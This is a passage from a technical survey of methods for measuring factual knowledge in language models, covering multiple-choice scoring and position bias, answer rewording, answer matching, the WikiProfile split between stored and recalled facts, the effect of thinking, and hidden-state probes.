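|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA (science questions) | 33.2% | 43.8% | 58.0% |
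| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 61.0% | 57.4% | 66.7% |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 73.5% | 67.0% | 63.3% |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 57.6% | 77.2% | 53.5% |

PMI did best on most of the datasets tested, but it scored ten points lower than raw probability on ARC-Easy. A tester who computes all three scores and reports the highest is fitting the method to the answers, so choosing one beforehand is safer.

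### BEAR and the choice of wrong answers

Candidate scoring makes it possible to test facts that LAMA had to leave out because it accepts only single-token answers. *BEAR* (Wiland, Ploner and Akbik, 2024) reports that one version of BERT splits 32% of country names into several tokens and that the RoBERTa models split 88%. The BEAR benchmark inserts each candidate into a template, producing sentences such as "The capital of Uganda is Kampala" and "The capital of Uganda is Thimphu". The model passes if it gives the true sentence the highest probability.

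Multiplying token probabilities in order works only for left-to-right models. For BERT and similar models, Wiland and colleagues score each token by hiding it and any later tokens of the same word, then add up the log probabilities. They found that scoring the whole sentence worked significantly better for these models than scoring only the answer's tokens. One likely reason is that the whole-sentence score also reflects how well "Uganda" fits a sentence containing "Kampala". Summing over tokens also tended to work better than averaging, for the reason that favours Wollongong in the example.

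BEAR covers 7,731 facts in 60 relations. It excludes relations that change quickly, such as where people live, as well as facts with several right answers and subjects whose names reveal the answer. It favours well-known subjects. For most relations, the candidate answers are the 5 to 25 objects BEAR uses for that relation, and each is right equally often. Always giving the same answer therefore scores no better than random guessing, which scores 4.7%.

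Wiland and colleagues tested 22 models on BEAR. The best, Llama 2 13B, scored 66.9%, while GPT-2 XL scored 26.2% and the larger BERT model 19.9%. BERT had scored 32.3% on LAMA with about 21,000 candidates, so a shorter list doesn't guarantee a higher score. Scores also depend on which facts are tested. When the researchers scored both benchmarks by sentence probability, using only the relations and templates the two share, BEAR was still harder. They attribute this to its balanced answers and less revealing names. The gaps between models were also smaller on BEAR, perhaps because LAMA favours models trained mainly on Wikipedia.

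The wrong options in BEAR are plausible in type but can still be easy to reject. For a question about a capital, they are the capitals of other countries. Sydney isn't a national capital, so it isn't among the options, and a model that prefers Sydney to Canberra would pass as long as it preferred Canberra to Thimphu and Buenos Aires. A model that knew only that Canberra is in Australia would score 100% against three foreign capitals, but 25%, by guessing, against Sydney, Perth and Melbourne.

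Khodja and colleagues at the French telecommunications company Orange developed a measure that defines knowledge by comparing the right answer with distractors. As Semenov and Sennrich apply it, a model knows a fact if it gives the true sentence a higher probability than every version in which a distractor replaces the object. The distractors must be of the same type as the right answer, so a city is compared only with other cities. With 50 distractors, a random guess is right about 2% of the time.

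This measure can count a fact as known even when the model fails at open completion. The model in the earlier Lindgren example, which ranks "1907" above "Vimmerby", fails by LAMA's rule but passes when the distractors are other towns. "Knows" then means only that the model prefers the correct answer to these distractors. Matching the distractors to the answer's type keeps out absurd alternatives, but the list may still omit the town the model is most likely to confuse with Vimmerby.

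### Letters and positions

In a lettered test, the model has to connect each answer to a letter, and it may favour a letter or a position regardless of the answer. A tester can reveal this by rotating the options so that each answer appears once under every letter. A model that always chooses Canberra will then pick each of the four letters once, while a model that always chooses A will pick four different cities.

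Researchers often summarise the bias by how unevenly a model's answers fall on the letters. Ok, Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, prove that when the options rotate like this, the usual summary combines two kinds of behaviour:

SD of letter shares = flip rate × positional skew

SD is the standard deviation. The flip rate is the share of questions for which the chosen answer changes with the order. The positional skew is the SD of the letter shares among those questions.

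Suppose reordering the options changes one model's answer on 40% of questions, and on those questions it chooses A 40% of the time and each other letter 20% of the time. A second model's answer changes on only 10% of questions, but on those it chooses A 85% of the time and each other letter 5% of the time. If both models' remaining answers are spread evenly across the four letters, both choose A for 31% of all their answers, and the standard deviation of the four letters' shares is 0.035 for both. But the order of the options affects four times as many of the first model's answers.

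Across 41 versions of open models and 12 benchmarks, higher flip rates went with lower accuracy (rank correlation −0.95). Within a benchmark, answers tended to change on questions where the model's top two options had similar probabilities. A changed answer therefore often reflects uncertainty about the question, while the skew mostly reflects the model's bias toward particular letters.

One way to remove a liking for letters is to calibrate the output against a content-free input. The tester replaces the question and options with meaningless text and records the probabilities of the letters. Suppose A gets 0.40 and the others 0.20 each. If a real question then gives A 0.36 and B 0.30, dividing by the content-free values yields 0.9 for A and 1.5 for B, so the calibrated answer is B. This is the same idea as PMI, applied to letters. (The best-known version, contextual calibration, uses a slightly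 more general formula and averages over several content-free inputs.)

The method assumes that the model has the same preferences with meaningless text as with real questions. Ok and colleagues note that estimates from meaningless text can make results worse. They instead estimated the letter preferences from 5% of the real questions. As a check, they also divided by the same estimates assigned to the wrong letters, which increased the skew.

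Another remedy is to ask each question twice, with the options in opposite orders, then multiply each answer's two probabilities and choose the answer with the largest product. Dividing out the letter preferences and combining two orders each roughly halved the effect of the correct answer's position on accuracy. But only combining orders made answers change less often when the options were reordered, by about a third. For some of the questions whose answers became stable, the model chose the same wrong answer each time, so a stable answer doesn't prove that the model knows the fact.

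The size of the problem in recent models depends on how they answer. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) used MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions in 57 subjects. They put the right answer under A for every question, then under B, C and D in turn. The table shows the difference between each model's best and worst accuracy, in percentage points.

| Model | Direct answer | Direct answer after five examples | Step-by-step reasoning |
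|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.8 | 3.4 | 2.9 |
| Qwen3 235B | 12.1 | 10.1 | 2.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 7.2 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 |

Li and colleagues conclude that larger models are less biased. The smallest model is clearly the worst, but the trend is uneven, since Qwen3 235B did worse than the much smaller Qwen3 32B when answering directly. Reasoning had a more consistent effect than size, and position had almost no effect on DeepSeek-V3.2 when it reasoned at length. Results in English don't always hold in other languages. GPT-5.2's difference in Chinese was 20.8 points with step-by-step reasoning.

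### The first token and the written answer

A tester can find the model's choice by comparing the probabilities of the answer letters as the first token of its response, or by letting it write a full response and looking for the letter there. For a model trained to chat, the two methods can disagree. Such a model may begin with "The answer is" or "Sure", which leaves little first-token probability for the letters. If "The" has probability 0.90, "A" 0.04 and "B" 0.03, the first-token method records A, even if the full response would be "The correct option is B."

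*Look at the Text* (2024) compared the two methods on MMLU. Gemma 7B scored 30.2% by its first token, not far above chance, and 50.8% by its written answers. Llama 2 13B scored 40.2% and 47.6%, and Mistral 7B scored almost the same by both methods, at 53.2% and 53.6%. These were chat versions of models that are now old, but tuning can give any model the habit of phrasing that causes the gap. *My Answer is C* (2024) found that first-token answers were also more sensitive to the prompt's format and more biased towards particular options. Some of the bias that testers find in a tuned model's letter probabilities may therefore not appear in its written answers.

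### Choosing without the question

Wrong answers can differ from right ones in style, length or level of detail, and a model may learn to spot the difference. To see how well this could work, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small model, Qwen3 4B, to pick the right option without seeing the question, and tested it on questions it had not trained on (*Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*).

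| Benchmark | Random guessing | Options only |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 25% | 39% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% |
| TruthfulQA v2 | 50% | 83% |

MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU with ten options instead of four, and GPT-4 Turbo wrote many of the additional wrong answers. These seem to have been easy to tell from the right answers, even though adding options should make guessing harder. HellaSwag has a similar weakness. GoldenSwag is a cleaner subset of HellaSwag that other researchers selected to reduce such shortcuts, but the trained model scored higher on it (93%) than on the original (87%).

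These figures measure a weakness in the benchmarks and don't show that ordinary models exploit it. Without the special training, Qwen3 4B scored 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone, and a model that can see the question may not rely on such clues. Some of the success may also come from knowledge, because many TruthfulQA options are complete statements and a model could pick out the true one without seeing the question. Still, a tester can run the same check on any list of options, and a score well above chance is a reason to rewrite the distractors.

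### Judging one answer at a time

True-or-false questions avoid comparisons between options, but a single one proves little. A model that answers "yes" to Canberra may also answer "yes" to Sydney, and a model that tends to answer "yes" will do well on any set of true statements. The tester therefore needs to ask about wrong answers too. Chandak and colleagues count a question as correct only if the model answers "yes" to the right option and "no" to every wrong one. With four options, random yes-or-no answers would meet this standard (1/2)⁴, or about 6%, of the time, compared with 25% for picking a letter at random.

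The wording of the answer options can also affect accuracy. *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways* (2025) replaced "True or False" with "Yes or No" in mathematics questions for GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model. The model's accuracy fell by 15 points in one setting and 27 in another. With a prompt to solve the problem first, the drop was only about 0.3 points. The effect may be smaller when current models are tested on factual recall, because GPT-3.5 is weak by current standards and recalling a fact requires less reasoning than solving a mathematics problem.

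### Rewording the options

Even with the question and the list of answers fixed, the wording of each answer affects its probability. *ParaEval* is a method for reducing this effect, described by Janeiro, Videau and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?*. It scores the text of the answers, not letters. Claude Opus 4.6 writes up to five new wordings of every option, right and wrong, and each option gets the score of its most probable wording:

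score(a) = max [log P(a⁽⁰⁾ | q), log P(a⁽¹⁾ | q), …, log P(a⁽⁵⁾ | q)]

Here a⁽⁰⁾ is the original wording. In one question about ecology, a small model gave the wrong answer "mutualism" a higher probability than the correct "parasite-host", but it gave the more usual term "parasitism" a much higher probability than either. Rewording can also show that a model got a question right only because of how the answers were worded. Asked about speed at depth, the model gave the right answer, "They slow down", about 13 times the probability of "They speed up". With the best wordings, "Their speed decreases" and "Their speed increases", the probabilities were almost equal, and the wrong answer's was slightly higher.

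To test ParaEval, the researchers needed models that had the same knowledge but tended to phrase it differently, so they trained English models on educational web text and Spanish models on a translation of it. At one billion parameters, the English model scored 2.7 points higher on MMLU than the Spanish model did on the Spanish version. ParaEval reduced the gap to 0.5 points. They also trained an English model on text translated into Spanish and back. It scored 2.3 points lower than the original English model on ARC-Easy, but only 0.1 points lower under ParaEval. Neither PMI nor length normalisation removed the gap between English and Spanish on ARC-Easy, which was 5.3 points with raw probability, 4.4 with PMI and 8.0 with normalisation by tokens.

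They also reworded the right answers and the distractors separately. Rewording only the distractors lowered accuracy on the ARC benchmarks by 12 to 13 points. The table shows the English scores after rewording only the right answer and after rewording every option.

| Model | Benchmark | Original wording | Right answer reworded | All options reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Their 1B model | ARC-Easy | 72.3% | 79.9% | 70.4% |
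| Their 8B model | ARC-Challenge | 54.4% | 68.2% | 56.7% |
| Their 8B model | MMLU | 41.2% | 69.6% | 42.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | MMLU | 53.1% | 66.0% | 54.1% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | MMLU | 54.6% | 66.1% | 55.4% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | MMLU | 48.6% | 61.4% | 50.0% |
| Nemotron 3 120B | MMLU | 58.4% | 66.9% | 59.7% |

Janeiro and colleagues take the gains from rewording the right answer as a sign that many errors come from mismatched phrasing rather than missing knowledge. But this test tries up to six wordings of the right answer and only one of each wrong answer. If a model knew nothing and all nine wordings, six right and three wrong, were equally likely to score highest, the right answer would win 6/9, or 67%, of the time. When every option has the same number of wordings, the 8B model's gain on MMLU shrinks from 28 points to one. ParaEval may still favour the right answer a little, because one wording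 of that answer can be Claude's free answer to the question, which the researchers add only if it is correct.

The researchers call the last four models in the table frontier models, though stronger ones now exist. ParaEval narrowed the gap between English and Spanish in all 15 comparisons with these models, by 0.4 to 3.2 points. On MMLU, Qwen's gap fell from 7.3 to 4.1 points and Llama's from 5.0 to 4.5. Large models are therefore sensitive to wording too. Their developers did not train them on matched English and Spanish text, so the remaining gaps may reflect real differences in knowledge.

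Scoring each answer by its best wording resembles the "any" rule for paraphrased questions, but it is less lenient because the wrong answers get the same advantage. Adding up the probabilities of an answer's wordings, which deals with surface-form competition more directly, closed the gaps almost as well. Averaging their log probabilities did not, because one awkward wording can lower the score of an answer whose other wordings are probable.

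### Grading free answers instead

Testers adopted restricted answers largely because free-form answers were hard to grade. Chandak and colleagues argue that this reason no longer holds. In their method, answer matching, the model answers the question without seeing any options, and a second model judges only whether the response means the same as a reference answer. The second model doesn't need to know the fact, so even a small one can grade the response.

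They first tested this on hard mathematics problems, where a program can check free answers exactly. The table shows how well each method agreed with that check for one model, Qwen2.5 7B. The measure is Scott's π, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

| Method | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Candidate scoring | 0.07 |
| Lettered options | 0.26 |
| Judging each option separately | 0.43 |
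| Free answer, judged by DeepSeek-V3 without a reference | 0.72 |
| Free answer, matched to a reference by a 1.7B model | 0.97 |

The model scored about 50% when it judged each option separately and about 52% with answer matching, even though the two methods often disagreed about individual questions. Of the errors where lettered options disagreed with the check, 85% were questions that the model got right with options but wrong without them.

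The comparison favours free answers by design, because the standard is whether the model can produce the answer. If the aim is to test recognition, an answer that the model picks from a list but can't produce isn't an error in the test. Candidate scoring is also at a greater disadvantage here than it would be for capital cities, because the tester reads the model's probabilities before it can work through the problem.

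On natural-language questions, where no program can check the answers, people graded 800 responses from four models. When recent models judged whether responses matched the reference answers, they agreed with the human graders about as well as the graders agreed with one another. Grading by matching also changed which models scored highest. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, accuracy fell by more than 20 points when the options were removed, and the best model tested scored 60%. Testing this way cost no more than using lettered options, because models wrote longer responses when they had options to consider. They often solved the problem first, then tried again or went through the options one by one if their answer wasn't listed.

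Removing the options can also make questions ambiguous again, because many exam questions rely on them to show what kind of answer the examiner wants. Chandak and colleagues discarded more than half of the questions when they kept only those that were specific enough and had a single right answer. They also didn't test whether the matcher would wrongly accept a vague response or several answers at once.

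## Is a fact that the model fails to give missing, or only hard to recall?

Calderon and colleagues distinguish a fact that a model never stored (an "empty shelf") from one that it stored but can't produce (a "lost key"). Their benchmark, WikiProfile, separates the two cases by comparing a model's completions of the text that a fact came from with its answers to questions about that fact.

### Ten questions about each fact

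WikiProfile's 2,150 facts come from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia pages, which developers are likely to include in training data. Each fact links a subject to an object that appears later in the text. For example, one fact links the band Love and Money to its founding bassist, Bobby Paterson.

| What the questions test | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Encoding | 2 | The Wikipedia text about the band, cut off just before "Bobby Paterson", and the same text followed by a question asking for the bassist |
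| Knowledge | 4 | Two wordings of a direct question asking for the bassist, and two of a reversed question asking for the band |
| Recognition | 4 | The four knowledge questions, each with four answer options |

The text before the gap averages 116 words. A model passes a question if more than half of its gradable responses are correct. It counts as knowing a fact if it passes all four knowledge questions, and as having encoded the fact if it passes at least one of the two encoding tasks. The encoding rule is more lenient because reproducing a fact in one setting is enough to show that the model has stored it.

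The researchers tested knowledge with and without "thinking", in which the model writes out intermediate text before it answers. They tested encoding only without thinking, because thinking might let a model work out a fact it hasn't stored. Each fact then falls into one of five profiles.

| Profile | Encoded? | Known? | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | Yes | Without thinking | 72.2% | 61.6% | 36.2% |
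| Recall with thinking | Yes | Only with thinking | 14.9% | 21.5% | 8.6% |
| Recall failure | Yes | No | 10.9% | 12.2% | 31.6% |
| Inference without encoding | No | Only with thinking | 0.3% | 0.8% | 0.5% |
| Encoding failure | No | No | 1.6% | 4.0% | 23.1% |

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 95% to 98% of the facts. They failed to recall 26% to 34% without thinking and 11% to 12% with thinking. For GPT-5, recall failures outnumbered encoding failures three to one.

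Calderon and colleagues tested 13 models, including four sizes of Gemma 3. Encoding failures fell from 85% of facts in the 1-billion-parameter Gemma to 23% in the 27-billion-parameter one, while recall failures rose from 13% to 32%. The researchers conclude that scaling adds to what a model stores but doesn't necessarily improve recall. However, the larger model has many more encoded facts that it could fail to recall. Measured as a share of encoded facts, direct recall improved from about 6% in the smallest Gemma to about 47% in the largest.

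### Rare facts

Calderon and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Pro had encoded most rare facts but directly recalled them less often than popular ones. Researchers had usually attributed language models' long-standing weakness on rarely mentioned facts to a lack of capacity to store them. The study compared facts from the least-viewed fifth of its Wikipedia pages with facts from the most-viewed fifth. The model had encoded 94.5% of the rare facts and 99.5% of the popular ones, a gap of 5 points. Of the facts it had encoded, it directly recalled 63.3% of the rare ones and 84.6% of the popular ones, a gap of 21 points.

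Failed recall accounts for more of the lost answers than missing facts do. But the model encodes close to 100% of both rare and popular facts, so the difference in percentage points understates how much rarity affects storage. Rare facts were 11 times as likely as popular ones to be missing (5.5% against 0.5%). Among encoded facts, rare ones were only 2.4 times as likely not to be recalled (36.7% against 15.4%).

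Page views measure readers' interest, not how often the training text states a fact. In *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) trained small models on a copy of Wikipedia in which they had labelled mentions of people, places and other entities, including indirect ones such as "the team". The number of passages that mention both the subject and the answer tracked the models' accuracy better than page views did. Calderon and colleagues expect a more direct measure of frequency to strengthen their results.

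### Reversed questions

A model that has learned "A is B" often can't answer when asked what B is. Berglund and colleagues named this the reversal curse. In WikiProfile, 12 of the 13 models recalled fewer encoded facts when the question was reversed. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of encoded facts when asked directly and 74% when asked in reverse. But when the questions came with answer options, reversed ones were easier than direct ones for nine models and about as hard for the other four. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models have learned the link in both directions and only have trouble recalling it in reverse.

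The multiple-choice result doesn't establish this, because the options let a model recall the fact in the direction it learned. For example, a reversed question asks which band Bobby Paterson formed with three former members of Friends Again, and "Love and Money" is one of the options. A model that has learned only the link from the band to its bassist can start from the band's name, recall the bassist and check that he matches the question.

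A model can also pick an option because it fits the question well. *Knowing Without Naming* (Xia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured this by having models match a definition to one of four words. When the right word was replaced with a wrong one that suited the definition, models chose the replacement 28% to 41% of the time. They chose the right word 48 to 61 percentage points more often when it was available, so fit explains only part of their success.

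Another objection is that looking only at encoded facts could favour direct questions, because the encoding tasks ask for the same answer as the direct questions do. Calderon and colleagues reply that reversed questions are still harder across all facts, and when they compare answers of the same type, such as people or places.

### What thinking adds

Thinking helped most where recall without it was weakest. It raised Gemini 3 Pro's recall by 20.1 points for rare encoded facts and 11.3 points for popular ones. For GPT-5, it added 19 points on reversed questions and 12 on direct ones, which narrowed the gap between the two kinds of question from nine points to two.

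In models trained to think, thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that were encoded but not directly known. For facts that were not encoded, Calderon and colleagues give the range as 5% to 15% in one place and 5% to 20% in another. Their published shares imply about 19% for GPT-5 mini, which fits only the wider range.

Most of the models trained to think gave correct answers more consistently when they thought first. Thinking could also make answers more varied, so that the right one turns up more often by luck, but extra variety would not make a model more consistent. The Gemma models, which were only prompted to reason step by step, did show the pattern expected from variety. The three larger ones answered more questions correctly at least once but fewer consistently.

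A model might also derive the answer from other facts. Calderon and colleagues think this is less likely, because their questions need only one step and because thinking rarely helps with facts the model has not encoded. The second reason is weaker, since a model that lacks a fact may also lack the related facts needed to derive it.

In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) studied three models whose thinking can be switched on or off. They sampled 100 answers to each of 2,000 questions. With thinking on, each model answered more of the questions correctly at least once, and one model did so for nearly twice as many. Thinking did not help more on questions labelled as needing several steps than on simple ones, though few questions had that label.

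They then replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's thinking with the sentence "Let me think." repeated until it was as long as the original. The table shows the average accuracy of a single answer on their two question sets.

| What came before the answer | SimpleQA Verified | EntityQuestions |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20.6% | 45.7% |
| Repeated filler | 26.2% | 55.4% |
| Normal thinking | 27.9% | 56.9% |
| Normal thinking, counting only texts whose stated facts were all correct | 31.3% | 59.8% |

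Filler with no useful content thus produced much of the gain in single-answer accuracy. Writing the sentence only once helped less, so the model seems to benefit from the extra computation that a longer text allows. On SimpleQA Verified, however, the benefit declined beyond about 2,000 tokens of filler.

The content of the thinking helped too. Gekhman and colleagues extracted the facts the model had mentioned while thinking, removed any that gave away the answer, and gave the rest back to the model with thinking turned off. These facts helped more than filler of the same length. For example, the model correctly named the tenth king of Nepal after receiving its own list of the first nine.

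Recalling related facts can also mislead the model. On EntityQuestions, 71.1% of answers were right when every fact in the model's thinking was correct, but only 32.2% were right when at least one was wrong. Part of this difference arises because hard questions produce more wrong facts and more wrong answers, but a smaller difference remained between answers to the same question.

*Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that reasoning models don't, by default, reason as well as they could when recalling facts, and that reinforcement learning can improve this reasoning. Some of the 11% to 12% of facts that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro failed to recall even with thinking may therefore be recoverable.

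### Does the test create the gap?

A model might complete a Wikipedia passage by inferring the answer, since 116 words of context can contain many clues. To limit this, Calderon and colleagues had a language model select only answers that it judged hard to guess from the context, and they switched thinking off for the encoding tasks. But that judgment doesn't measure how often models guess the answers correctly.

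We can estimate how much inference it would take to explain the result. Let *E* be the share of facts that pass the encoding test, *s* the share that the model has really stored, and *x* the share of unstored facts that it can infer from the passage. If every stored fact passes, then:

E = s + (1 − s)x, so s = (E − x) ÷ (1 − x)

For GPT-5, *E* is 0.953. If it could infer half of the facts it had not stored, it would still have stored about 91% of all the facts tested. That share would fall to 61.6%, the share it recalls directly, only if it could infer about 88% of the unstored facts. This seems unlikely when the answers include dates and exact figures. Inference may therefore inflate the encoding rate, but it probably doesn't explain the whole gap between encoding and direct recall. Running the encoding tasks on passages about events after a model's training would measure *x* directly.

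The scoring rules are a more serious problem. A model needs to pass only one of two encoding tasks but all four knowledge questions, so the rules would produce a gap even if all six were equally hard. GPT-5 directly recalled about 65% of its encoded facts under the full rule, but 82.9% when only the two direct questions counted. About half of its shortfall therefore comes from also requiring the reversed answers.

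Calderon and colleagues repeated the analysis with five other thresholds for the grade. Even at 0.99, the strongest models had encoded nearly all the facts, and more than 10% of facts were known only with thinking. The choice of 0.5 therefore matters little, but every version of the analysis uses the same lenient rule for encoding and strict rule for knowledge. The grader also seems reliable, since a second grader based on GPT-5 agreed with the original, based on Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 98.2% of 4,160 responses.

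The choice of facts favours high encoding rates. The facts come from Wikipedia, which is widely copied, and the selection process removed those for which a model with access to Google Search found the question unclear or gave several answers. Fewer than half of the 5,000 candidates remained. The researchers acknowledge that their findings may not generalise to other sources. Encoding rates may be much lower for facts from a local newspaper or a technical manual.

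The comparison to a lost key also fits only if a model stores each fact once and reaches it in different ways. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) found that different parameters support the same fact in different tasks. So a model may have stored what it needs to complete the Wikipedia sentence but not what it needs to answer a question. In that case, what looks like a recall failure would partly be a storage failure.

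### Storage without recall in invented biographies

In *Understanding Fact Recall in Language Models*, Zhang, Heinzerling and colleagues trained a three-billion-parameter Llama model on biographies of 10,000 invented people. They chose each person's birth date, job and other details at random, so the model could not infer them from the rest of the text. They also trained it on questions and answers about half of the people, then tested it on questions about the other half.

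One copy of the model learned all the biographies before the questions, and another learned both together. Both reproduced the details in the biographies at least 97% of the time, but the first answered only 35.9% of the new questions correctly, compared with 74.7% for the second. The first copy's accuracy was 78.9% for birth dates, which came first in every biography, and 16.4% for employers, which came fifth.

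This is good evidence that a model can store a fact in one context and fail to recall it in another, and that the order of training affects how often this happens. It doesn't show how common such failures are in models trained on ordinary text.

### Giving the model the start of the answer

Xia and colleagues tested whether a first letter helps six open models name a word from its definition, much as hearing the first sound often helps people who have a word on the tip of their tongue. Each model failed to produce an acceptable word in 21 attempts for 15% to 29% of the English definitions. On those definitions, supplying the correct first letter raised the success rate by 50 percentage points compared with trying again, while a wrong letter lowered it. The researchers can't tell whether the letter helped the models recall the word or only narrowed down the words that fit the definition.

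Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, applied the idea to factual questions by starting the model's response with the first token of the right answer. Across 16 open models, this corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors on English questions whose answers have more than one token. Starting with a random token instead lowered accuracy.

The first token of the right answer also carries information about the rest. If someone asks who wrote a famous book on evolution, "Charles" gives away most of the answer. Sok and colleagues therefore compared right starts with wrong ones of the same answer type to which the model had assigned equal probability. The models continued the right starts more confidently, which suggests that they recognised those starts. Thinking also let the models correct most of the errors that the first token had corrected.

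A model that starts an answer correctly often still gets the full answer wrong. Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in another paper called *On the Tip of the Tongue*, adjusted the final internal state of eight small models to favour the right first token. That token was sometimes readable in earlier layers even when the model chose another. The adjustment recovered it in more than 80% of failures, but only 30% to 38% of the full answers were right. When the first token was right but the full answer was wrong, the model may lack the fact, or it may have continued with a different name that starts the same way.

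Models do not recognise every answer that they fail to recall. In *Weakness Localization Is Not Enough* (2026), models passed a matching recognition question in only 37.8% of recall failures. The facts in the other 62.2% are more likely to be missing.

### Tracing facts back to the training data

For most commercial models, nobody outside the company can check whether a fact was in the training data. In *LUMOS*, Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026) used OLMo 2, a family of models whose training data is public. They wrote multiple-choice questions about entities that appear often in this data and entities whose names appear exactly once. They also asked about events that happened after the models' release. A random guess would be right 25% of the time.

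| Model | Frequent entities | Entities named once | Later events |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 86.5% | 53.6% | 33–34% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 87.7% | 60.9% | 36–38% |
| OLMo 2 32B | 92.2% | 68.2% | 44% |

The models scored well above chance on entities named only once in their training data. Some of this success probably comes from clues in the questions and options, since the models also beat chance on events too recent to be in that data. But those scores are an imperfect baseline for guessing, because Ye and colleagues had removed every question that any of the three models answered correctly in open form, which probably made the remaining ones harder.

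If a fact appears in the training data, a wrong answer can't be explained by the model never having seen it, but the model may still have failed to store it. Ye and colleagues attribute the errors on rare entities to retrieval, based on evidence from the models' internal states rather than the answers themselves.

### Newer models

There seem to be no published WikiProfile results for models newer than GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3. *ShadowBench* (2026) reports that the accuracy of GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 falls by more than 20% on little-known entities. It attributes the drop to the models' reliance on an entity's name as the main trigger for recalling facts about it. That fits the idea that rare facts are hard to recall, but accuracy could also drop because the models never stored the facts.

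*Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) asked 1,094 questions about little-known facts for which sources give more than one account. The three strongest models failed to give any verified answer in only 2.2% to 2.7% of cases but left out part of the documented answer in 45% to 47%. Thinking made some leading models' answers much more complete, but it did not help consistently.

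## Do internal states hold facts that the output does not show?

A model may carry information about a fact in its activations even if it answers every question about that fact wrongly. Each layer's activations for one token form a hidden state, which typically has several thousand numbers in a model with eight billion parameters. *InnerThoughts* (Chételat, Cotnareanu and colleagues, 2025) points out that when a model answers a multiple-choice question, only the last layer's state at the last token decides which label it writes. Information in the other states affects the answer only if it reaches that one.

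A hidden-state probe reads such a state directly. The tester gives the model a question with a proposed answer, takes the hidden state *h* at the last token, and computes:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Here *w* holds one weight for each number in *h*, and *b* is a constant. The tester adjusts *w* and *b* using examples labelled right or wrong, and leaves the language model unchanged.

In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained a slightly more complex classifier of this kind to tell true statements from false ones. Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025) and got nearly the same results. With states from a middle layer of Llama 2 7B, the classifier was right about 83% of the time on topics it had not been trained on. When a model was asked whether each statement was true, its answers were right only about 56% of the time.

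However, sorting statements into true and false is weak evidence of knowledge. A probe might correctly label "Lindgren was born in Stockholm" as false because the model has low confidence in it, even if the model has no information about the right town.

### Knowledge as ranking

In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman and colleagues therefore compare right and wrong answers to the same question. For a question *q* and any method of scoring answers:

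K(q) = number of correct–incorrect pairs in which the correct answer scores higher ÷ number of such pairs

Suppose a model gives these invented scores to five answers about Lindgren's birthplace.

| Answer | Correct? | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Vimmerby | yes | 0.30 |
| Stockholm | no | 0.25 |
| Vimmerby in Småland | yes | 0.10 |
| Gothenburg | no | 0.05 |
| Malmö | no | 0.03 |

Two correct wordings and three wrong answers make six pairs. "Vimmerby" ranks above all three wrong answers, while "Vimmerby in Småland" ranks above Gothenburg and Malmö but below Stockholm. The correct answer ranks higher in five of the six pairs, so K is 5/6, or 0.83.

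The definition then averages K over all wordings of the question. A model knows a fact fully only if every pair is in the right order for every wording.

K differs from accuracy, the share of questions that a model answers correctly. If a question's only correct answer ranks above 99 wrong answers and below one, K is 0.99 for that question, even though the top-ranked answer is wrong.

The score can come from the model's output probabilities or from a probe. Gekhman and colleagues say that a model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if the probe's average K exceeds that of every output score by a statistically significant margin.

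### Answers the model never wrote

The study tested Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B, all trained to follow instructions, on about 1,700 questions. The answers collected for each question were the model's greedy answer, 1,000 sampled answers, and the reference answer if the model had not produced it. Another language model labelled each answer right or wrong.

They compared the probe with three output scores: the probability of writing the answer, the same probability corrected for length, and the probability of calling the answer correct when asked to judge it. The table shows some of Gemma's scores for the question "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine with the same name.

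| Answer | Correct? | Probability of writing it | Probability of judging it correct | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | no | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | no | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| Volvo Buses | yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| **K** | | 0.375 | 0.625 | 1 |

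Of the scores here, only the probe's ranks both correct answers above all the wrong ones. But it is below 0.5 even for "Volvo Buses", so a tester who used it to label answers one at a time would have marked all of them wrong.

The probe had a higher average K than the best output score for all three models and all four relations tested. The average relative gap was 40%, equivalent to a rise from 0.50 to 0.70. It was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. The best output score was always the model's judgment of a proposed answer, so these models could recognise correct answers they were unlikely to write.

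For 56% of questions, none of the 1,000 sampled answers was right. For 9% of all questions, the probe ranked the reference answer above every wrong one even though the model had never generated it. This share fell to 7.2% when the count also required that no other correct wording had appeared and that the reference answer had a probability below 0.01.

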